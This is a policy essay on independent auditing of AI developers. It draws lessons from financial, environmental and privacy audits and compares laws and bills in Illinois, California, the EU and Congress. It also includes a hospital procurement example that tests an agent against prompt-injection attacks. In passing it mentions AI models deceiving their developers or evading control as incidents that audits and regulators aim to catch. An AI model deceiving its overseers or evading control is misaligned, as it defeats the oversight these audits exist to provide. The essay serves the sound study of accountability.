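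In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or check manufacturers' records unless they had evidence that a device might be unsafe. New EU rules adopted that year require surprise visits to makers of many medical devices. Surprise matters even more for software, because an engineer can remove an unapproved tool from an AI agent in seconds and put it back after the auditors leave.

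The assessments of Facebook's privacy controls went wrong in a different way. Under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment every two years. PwC, a large accounting firm, concluded that the controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data through a quiz app. The leak affected up to 87 million people.

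Under the order, the assessor judged a privacy programme that Facebook had designed. Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied assessments under FTC orders, objected that they relied heavily on the companies' own assertions. In 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who has to gather and test evidence independently and can't rely mainly on management's statements. A regulator that orders an AI audit should include these terms from the start.

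### The allegations against Delve

Companies that sell compliance software have added another possible conflict of interest. Delve, an American start-up, sells a platform that helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and can introduce them to an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused the start-up of faking compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for them and supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that the audit firms signed without real checks. The writer also alleged that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to one of two audit firms.

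Delve denies faking anything. According to Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and customers may bring their own auditor. Delve says the board minutes are templates that customers must review and adapt, and that similar wording is normal when many companies follow the same standard.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later blamed a targeted cyberattack and a smear campaign. Kaushik also apologised to customers and admitted the company had fallen short of its standards as it grew. Kaushik said Delve would remove some audit firms from its network, halt any automation that touched auditors' work and offer free repeat audits. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, and that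 co-founder Selin Kocalar played this down as "parting ways". The allegations remain unproven.

Even by Delve's own account, customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. That order encourages auditors to confirm a conclusion already drafted. Any platform that recommends auditors also gains power over them. In the earlier calculation, permanently losing one client would cost the auditor $120,000 in profit, but losing a platform that supplied 100 such clients would cost it $12 million. An insurer reading Larkfield's report should therefore ask who introduced the auditor, and contact the auditor directly if the introducer profits from customers passing quickly.

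### How much of Gujarat's system would suit AI

The Gujarat reforms would suit ordinary organisations quite well. Thousands of companies like Larkfield need similar audits, so a regulator or industry body could assign auditors from a list, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The second team could export the agent's list of tools and compare it with what the first team reported. The typical back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit. Larkfield would have updated its agent at least once by then, so the first team would have to preserve a copy of the system and its logs.

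Such a system would be harder to apply to frontier developers because there are few of them and few people who can audit them. Random assignment among METR, Apollo Research and Transluce might send a specialist in model behaviour to inspect a data centre's physical security. Back-checks would also have to be much more frequent. If 20% of audits were back-checked, an evaluator with one client a year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check, compared with 3.5% for the team with 15 plants.

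Measurement is the bigger obstacle to paying AI auditors for accuracy. Engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chemical with the same equipment. But two honest teams may disagree about whether an AI model would deceive its developer because they ran different tests, and paying them for agreement would encourage them to copy each other. Paying for accuracy makes more sense for questions with a definite answer, such as how many employees can copy the model weights.

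Central payment is the easiest part to adopt. If six developers each paid $2 million a year into a fund, the fund could spend $12 million a year on evaluators, and no developer could cut off the income of an evaluator that criticized it. But someone would have to run the fund and set the fees, and a fee below the cost of the work would recreate Gujarat's old problem. A developer could also still refuse to give evaluators access, so a law or a binding contract would have to guarantee that access.

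Random assignment costs more when auditors need a long time to understand each client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. For a frontier developer, keeping the same team for two or three years and then drawing again from the qualified teams would be more practical than an annual lottery.

### Rotation, waiting periods and disclosure

Rotation limits friendships and brings in people who have no earlier report to defend. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, and cite a Californian rule that makes companies hire a new firm every six years to verify their greenhouse gas reports. American public companies have to change the partner in charge of their audit every five years, but can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial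 markets regulator, testified in favour of compulsory firm rotation, but Sarbanes-Oxley did not include it.

Gujarat's old system already limited a firm to three years at a plant, and 29% of readings were still false. Rotation doesn't help much if the auditee picks the replacement, because every candidate has a reason to appear lenient. Rotation also wastes what evaluators have learned. An evaluator who needs two months to learn a developer's systems would spend a third of a six-month posting learning them, but only a twelfth of a two-year posting. Rotating one or two members of a team at a time would lose less knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

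A cooling-off period stops auditors from going straight to work for a company they have examined. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm generally can't audit a public company if one of its top financial executives worked on that company's audit in the previous year. An AI evaluator who earned $300,000 and could earn $1 million at a developer would give up $700,000 by waiting a year, so some specialists would refuse to become evaluators. The study of American bank examiners found no sign that the prospect of a job at a bank made them lenient, which is a reason to keep the waiting period short and limit it to the companies a person has examined.

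Disclosure is much cheaper. Desai wants assessors to reveal relevant business relationships before they start work and to submit to independent quality reviews. In the United States, a public company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the outgoing auditor, which then states publicly whether it agrees with that account. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to quietly drop a critical evaluator.

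Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest, and the people they advised didn't discount that advice enough. Disclosing a conflict is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

### Lawsuits against auditors, and protection from them

Liability makes a careless audit more expensive for the auditor. In March 2026, Deloitte agreed to pay $34 million to shareholders of Scana, an American utility, after six years of litigation over its audits of an abandoned nuclear project. An arbitration panel awarded investors in a failed hedge fund about $9 million from the audit firm BDO, which has appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) describes both cases and notes that such suits are usually hard to bring.

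Lawsuits over AI audits might be harder still. Shareholders can measure their losses by the fall in a share price, but the victim of an AI-assisted hack would have to show that a better audit would have prevented it. Liability could also drive away the auditors most needed for AI, because a $34 million settlement that a large accounting firm can survive would probably bankrupt a small non-profit evaluator. Insurers would cover some of the risk, but they might also insist on narrow audits and cautious conclusions.

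Auditors need some legal protection. An American financial auditor who finds serious illegal acts must report them to the SEC if the company neither acts nor reports them itself, and the law shields the auditor from private lawsuits over what that report says. An AI law could give evaluators a similar shield when they warn a regulator in good faith, and forbid developers from withdrawing access in retaliation. The shield should not cover auditors who never looked at the evidence, because that would make certificates even less credible than they are now.

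### A public inspector of auditors

Before Enron's collapse, large American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and passed them. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced these reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the SEC. Companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects audits and fines or bars auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

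Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often risky ones, and examine whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinion, without repeating the whole audit. The PCAOB publishes the failures it finds in individual audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An equivalent body for AI audits could use the same method, provided its inspectors saw the evidence that developers redact from public reports.

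The PCAOB's record is mixed but mostly encouraging. In 2023 its inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, when it was 20% at the four largest firms. An audit can fail this test even if the company's accounts are correct, and the figures overstate the failure rate among all audits because inspectors choose audits that are more likely to have problems. Still, they show that serious flaws remained common after two decades of inspections. The strongest evidence in the board's favour comes from studies of the inspections' effects, including Liu's finding that clients of newly inspected auditors suffered fewer data breaches.

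Inspections can also reduce the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had stopped auditing public companies after the reform, and that these firms tended to be worse than those that stayed. Finance could manage without them, but frontier AI could not absorb a similar loss, so a new inspector would have to begin with training and warnings and ban auditors only for dishonesty.

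Auditors have also cheated the inspector. KPMG, another of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect to rework the files for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle the SEC's charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An inspector of AI auditors would have to keep its choice of audits as secret as its test questions.

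Political support may be the model's main weakness. Compulsory fees protect the PCAOB from annual fights over public money, but politicians can still rewrite its powers. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the idea. The board's chair left that July at the SEC's request. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* describes a broad decline in SEC enforcement that year, and Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that action against auditors was stalling. The PCAOB has since asked the public whether it should change its general approach to writing standards, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

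An AI inspector would need to examine some audits, though not all, because a register of auditors, the approach California has taken up, doesn't show how well they work. In the earlier calculation, inspecting one audit in ten would deter an auditor that earned only its fee from the client, even if inspectors noticed just half of the softened findings. It would not deter an auditor that also earned $100,000 a year from consulting, so the inspector would need a ban on such work as well.

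## Laws that require audits or license auditors

Most of the audits described so far were done because a company or its customers wanted them. A legislature can instead require companies to have an audit, decide who may work as an auditor, or give a legal benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, to companies that pass an audit. It can do any of these without the others. For example, Illinois has ordered audits of frontier developers but does not license auditors, while California has begun to regulate auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one.

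### Illinois's annual audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. California and New York already had transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

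The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that meet two tests. The company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and it must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. These tests make it fairly clear who is covered, but they would exempt a start-up that had spent $2 billion on a dangerous model and had almost no revenue.

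The audit duty and the duty to write and follow a safety framework both begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Auditors who start early may therefore have few records to test, although developers that already follow a framework under California's SB 53 will have some. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

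The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on its framework and public reports. The framework has to explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, responds to incidents, and protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. It also has to cover the company's internal use of its models. The act's main limitation is that the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised only to keep amateurs away from its weights could pass the audit by doing just that.

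Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may forbid them to take notes or make copies and may require them to work on its premises. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of live systems. A company that supplied only documents could therefore hide something like Larkfield's unapproved tool.

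The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract would count. Auditors also need relevant expertise and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even on what the key risks are and how they might arise.

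The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

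Illinois officials can ask to see the report itself, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. Officials could therefore see as little of the evidence as readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic did.

### What happens if a developer ignores the Illinois law

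A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The $1 million maximum is also about the same as Brundage and colleagues' lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone might not persuade a reluctant developer to commission a thorough audit. Bad publicity may be a stronger threat. The state will publish a list of large developers that have registered, and anyone can check which of them have posted a report.

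The act is weakest on the theft of model weights. A company has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but theft counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A criminal gang could use stolen weights for months before anyone was hurt and the company had to report the theft. A repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion might not count as a critical safety incident either, unless the AI had deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The annual auditor could still examine how well the company guarded its weights, but might arrive months after a theft.

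Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law has equivalent rules on incidents and independent audits. That could save developers from paying for overlapping audits and keep scarce auditors from repeating one another's work.

### Europe's mix of outside checks and self-assessment

The EU AI Act requires companies to check high-risk systems before selling them, but most can do the checking themselves. The act lists eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use, including biometrics, hiring, credit, critical infrastructure and policing. In seven of them, the company assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it meets the act's requirements, which include resistance to attacks such as data poisoning.

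Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception and may need approval from a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has designated. A provider can avoid this by fully following harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. If those standards aren't ready, the provider has to use a notified body, so delays in writing them could create more work for certifiers.

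AI that is part of a regulated product usually goes through that product's existing approval process. Legislators have also postponed the rules for such AI until August 2028.

| System | Who checks it before sale | When the AI Act's high-risk rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | The provider | December 2027 |
| Facial recognition that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | December 2027 |
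| Other high-risk facial recognition | Usually a notified body | December 2027 |
| AI that diagnoses disease from scans | Usually a notified body, under medical device law | August 2028 |

Larkfield's agent would probably need no check under these rules, because the list of "high-risk" uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of claims. An agent that can redirect payments may still be a serious security risk.

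When a notified body examines a biometric system, it reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents, and it can ask for the training data. Its certificate lasts up to four years. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not. This is a sensible way to handle weekly updates if the plan is specific, but a plan that said only "We will improve the model" would allow almost any change.

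Frontier models fall under a different part of the act. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they comply with the act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

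The exemption for an unsuccessful search is understandable, given how few evaluators there are, but it weakens the duty where expertise is scarcest. It also gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

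On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the outside bodies that would examine AI developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, due by 2029, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

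The Transparency Coalition explains in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that only auditors on the register will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits. The rule could affect far more than the handful of organisations that study frontier models. Depending on how broadly the state interprets "audit", it might cover the small security firm that a company like Larkfield hires to attack its agent.

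Registration is cheaper for the state than licensing, because a register can simply record who auditors are and which rules they have agreed to follow, while a licensing authority also judges whether they are competent before they start. Either way, the state would need to inspect some audits, as the PCAOB does.

Registering auditors before anyone has agreed on what they should do is also risky. A firm could advertise its place on a state register while using tests that miss obvious attacks. California has partly dealt with this by passing the two bills together, but the working groups will have to finish their standards in time for the register to apply them. If the standards are too demanding at first, the small non-profits that currently know the most about frontier models could struggle to qualify, leaving the market to large accounting firms.

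Virginia is moving more slowly. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend legislation. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Waiting would let Virginia learn from California's working groups, but auditors would face different rules in each state unless the two coordinated.

### Protection from lawsuits for companies that pass

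Some advocates of outside audits want to reward companies for passing them. In 2019 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them. Early versions of California's SB 813 built on a similar idea. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI developers, giving them a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

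The defence would have given developers a reason to seek an audit without legally requiring one. It could also have made court rulings more predictable. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field with few settled practices, and an expert certifier may be better placed to decide that in advance.

But protection from lawsuits makes a certificate much more valuable, and so makes a lenient certifier more valuable too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year and that certification would halve that. The certificate is then worth $10 million a year, even if the audit costs only $1 million. The developer would have a strong reason to choose the certifier most likely to approve it, and the losses from a wrong approval would fall on the people harmed.

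The bill no longer included that protection when Newsom signed it. The final law focuses on standards for the verifiers. Setting standards first is better because a state can add a legal benefit later, once it knows which certificates justify one.

Ordinary cybersecurity law offers a milder version of this. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001. Connecticut protects such businesses only from punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant, so victims can still recover their losses. Connecticut's approach would suit AI better, at least while audits are new. South Korea's reduced fines for certified companies show the risk of being too generous.

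### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws requiring outside audits of algorithms that have been in force long enough to judge. Enforced since July 2023, it bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify job applicants.

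Auditors calculate "impact ratios" for sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers for these disclosures and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 95% of employers, which had no published audit, did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the paper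 calls "null compliance".

The city did little to find violations. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement, published in December 2025. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters were sent to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

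The law concerns discrimination, and checking for bias is quite different from checking whether somebody can steal model weights, but its enforcement problems would matter just as much for AI security. Illinois avoids the worst of them by using computing power and revenue to define who needs an audit, and by publishing a list of registered developers. A state that extended audits to thousands of ordinary firms would find this harder, because it would have to decide which uses of AI were risky enough to require one.

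### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't sell related consulting services to the company in the 12 months before or after the audit. Unlike Illinois, the EU also requires the company to respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, either by reporting what it has done about them or by explaining why it disagrees.

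Most of the platforms published their first audit reports in late November 2024, so getting the audits done was much less of a problem than in New York. The reports were also more critical than one might expect, given that the platforms chose their own auditors. The auditors found that platforms met many of their obligations, but they gave several platforms a negative overall opinion, which can result from failing a single obligation.

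The auditors had more trouble with broad duties than with specific ones. Deciding whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks to elections or public health is much harder than checking whether it offers users a way to appeal, because the law sets no precise threshold for "enough". Auditors often used definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had developed. They declined to reach conclusions on some duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

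That caution left gaps in some of the most contentious areas, and the Commission had to fill them itself. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, after an investigation that began before the first audit reports appeared. The audits gave the public and the Commission new information, but it is still unclear how much they changed what platforms do.

AI laws should state some duties precisely enough to test, such as "No employee acting alone may copy the model weights." A general duty to "protect the model weights" leaves room for argument about which benchmark to apply.

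### The bills before Congress

American legislators are considering several ways to use auditors at frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

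| Proposal | Who examines developers | What the government could do | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
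| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Require approval before a model's release | Keeps stronger state laws | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model only over an imminent risk of very large harm | Overrides some state laws | Confidential draft, since leaked |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing.

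That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The very largest, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would also have had to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

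The IVO had a much more demanding job than an Illinois auditor. It had to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, and report at least every six months. Two competent teams could easily disagree on this judgment, and the bill left the regulator to set minimum requirements for IVOs' methods. Even so, an audit that judges whether a company's precautions are good enough is more useful than one that only checks whether the company kept its own promises.

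The July bill also dealt with several weaknesses in existing audits:

- The IVO would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not first negotiate a softer version in private.
- It could interview staff and examine systems as well as read documents.
- Officials could see the unredacted report, and the regulator would settle disputes about what the public version left out.
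- The regulator could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.
- Any unauthorised access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anybody was hurt.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that refused to hire an IVO for 30 days could owe $30 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

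But the duty to hire an IVO would not start until a year after the regulator had licensed one with room for a new client, so it would never start if nobody qualified. The regulator could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. That is a mistake, because better training methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill also went too far in protecting IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception was for death or serious physical injury, and even then the victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could not sue the IVO, however careless its work. The regulator could revoke an IVO's licence, which would give the IVO some reason to be careful, but a small auditor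 about to close would have little to lose. A cap on damages would protect auditors from ruin while keeping them liable for negligence.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft could expose trade secrets and private records, the Washington Examiner reports in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Outside auditors create another route for leaks, as the attacks on METR showed. The July version let developers impose narrowly tailored security rules on IVOs, which seems better than keeping IVOs away from sensitive systems.

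### Government evaluators or private ones

The SAFE AI Act would avoid much of the conflict over who pays by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Its sponsors announced an outline on November 19 in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and have since published the discussion draft.

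Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The original SB 813 would have done nearly the opposite, offering protection from lawsuits as a reward. But the government would have to recruit enough evaluators, and they could become too friendly with the developers hosting them, as some bank examiners did with banks. Private auditors could still help by checking the government's work.

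Schiff's MONITOR Act keeps private verifiers but gives their work more weight, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Verifiers could then help stop a dangerous release instead of only describing it afterwards, but a dishonest verifier could also do more damage.

Anthropic's draft bill would require less of developers. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The government could intervene only if the expected harm exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. Poorly guarded model weights might not meet that test, because a thief could wait months before using them. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible and says it has advocated them since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's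 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins and well before California's register is due.

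## How purchasing requirements enforce safety and ethical principles

A customer can demand better security without waiting for legislation. If a hospital will buy an AI system only from a supplier that passes certain tests, suppliers that want the sale have a reason to prepare for them. The hospital also keeps some power after signing the contract, because it can stop paying. But a requirement affects the product only if the buyer maintains it through several stages of the purchase, and buyers often fail to do so.

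### Following a requirement through a purchase

Wexcombe, a hospital invented for this example, receives 20,000 messages a month from patients. It wants an AI agent to answer routine questions, book appointments and pass urgent messages to a nurse. Its policy requires any AI it uses to be secure, fair and accountable.

Wexcombe's staff begin the purchase with market research, asking suppliers what they offer and other hospitals what has gone wrong. They learn that agents like this are vulnerable to prompt injection, and that only some suppliers let outsiders test for it. Buyers who skip this stage may never raise such risks with suppliers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. One described a team that bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier whether it might give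 false answers.

Wexcombe then limits eligibility to bidders that let testers attack their agents and hold an ISO or SOC 2 certificate covering the service. These rules are easy to apply because each bidder either meets them or doesn't, but they may exclude a good supplier that is too new to have a certificate.

The next step is scoring, where a principle can lose its effect if a low price makes up for poor security. Suppose Wexcombe gives 50 points for how well the agent works, 40 for price and 10 for security. Two suppliers both score 40 for how well their agents work. The first earns 9 for security and 26 for price, a total of 75. The second earns 2 for security and 36 for price, and wins with 78. Wexcombe therefore sets a minimum security score of 6 and rejects any bid below it, whatever the price.

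The winning bidder's promises become duties when they are written into the contract. Promises made only in a sales presentation are hard to enforce, and a careless buyer may discover the contract's terms only in an emergency. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues had trouble reaching its supplier, then found that its contract included only five support calls.

Cities often had to sign a contract before they could try an AI product, and some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. Wexcombe avoids this by writing an acceptance test into the contract. It tests the system before paying for it and can end the contract if the agent fails.

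Monitoring starts when the agent goes live. Wexcombe repeats part of the test every month and after every model change, and stores the agent's logs on its own machines so that the supplier can't edit them.

Contract remedies have to cost the supplier more than fixing the fault would. Suppose the fee is $30,000 a month, the contract has six months left, and the repair would cost the supplier $50,000. If Wexcombe withholds 20% of the fee until the fault is fixed, the supplier loses only $36,000 by leaving it alone. If the deduction rises to 50% after the first month, the supplier loses $81,000, which is more than the repair would cost. Termination is the strongest remedy, but Wexcombe can credibly threaten it only if it has kept enough staff to answer the messages without the agent.

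### Secure, fair and accountable as contract terms

Wexcombe's lawyers, nurses and security team turn the three principles into the following terms.

| Principle | Threshold | Evidence | What the supplier must report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | In 500 attacks, the agent never opens another patient's record or sends data outside the hospital | A report by testers the hospital chooses, and access logs | Any suspected unauthorised access, within 24 hours | The hospital switches the agent off and pays nothing until it passes a new test; the supplier covers the cost of notifying patients |
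| Fair | Of 400 urgent messages in each of three languages, the agent misses no more than 6% in any language, and no language's rate is over 3 percentage points above the rate for English | Test results for each language, checked by nurses | Any urgent message missed in real use, within 24 hours | Nurses read every message in the affected language at the supplier's expense |
| Accountable | Of 100 actions drawn at random each month, at least 99 have a log showing the message, the records opened, the agent's version and the employee responsible | Logs that the hospital stores | Any lost log or unannounced change of model, within 24 hours | The hospital withholds 20% of the fee, rising to 50% after a month |

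These terms are far more useful than the principles alone because two people can check them and get the same answer, though each term still leaves something out.

If all 500 attacks fail, Wexcombe can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attacks would succeed, but it will have learned little about new kinds of attack. The wording also protects only other patients' records. It wouldn't prevent a controlling husband who knows his wife's password from asking the agent about her appointments, because the agent is supposed to open her record when someone logs in as her.

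The fairness limit balances the risk of failing a fair agent against the risk of passing an unfair one. With a limit of one percentage point, an agent that misses 2% of urgent messages in every language would fail about one test in five by chance. With a limit of three points, a fair agent would almost never fail, but an agent that misses 2% of urgent messages in English and 4% in Urdu would pass about four times in five. Larger tests would help, if the hospital can find enough realistic messages. No test of messages would detect unfairness to patients who can't use the messaging system.

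The accountability term ensures that a log names an employee, but not that the employee had real control. If a nurse has two hours to approve 300 of the agent's replies, she has 24 seconds for each. The log will still show that she approved them all, and she will take the blame for mistakes she had no time to catch.

The reporting duties can also reward suppliers for not looking for break-ins, because a supplier that doesn't look will rarely suspect one and so will rarely have to report one. This is another reason for the hospital to keep the logs.

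### What public buyers demand

Wexcombe could have started from several public sets of rules, which differ in both their principles and their force.

American federal agencies buy AI under a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). According to the OECD's summary (2026), its themes include avoiding dependence on one supplier, tracking performance and managing risk. A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" uses of AI. The National Law Review reports that agencies must provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal, and must stop or pause any high-impact use that does not meet the memorandum's requirements.

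A later memorandum concerns the content of a model's answers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", by applying two principles to large language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their purchasing policies (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The Department of Energy (2026), for example, made the new policy mandatory for its contracting officers. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB acts to keep it (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

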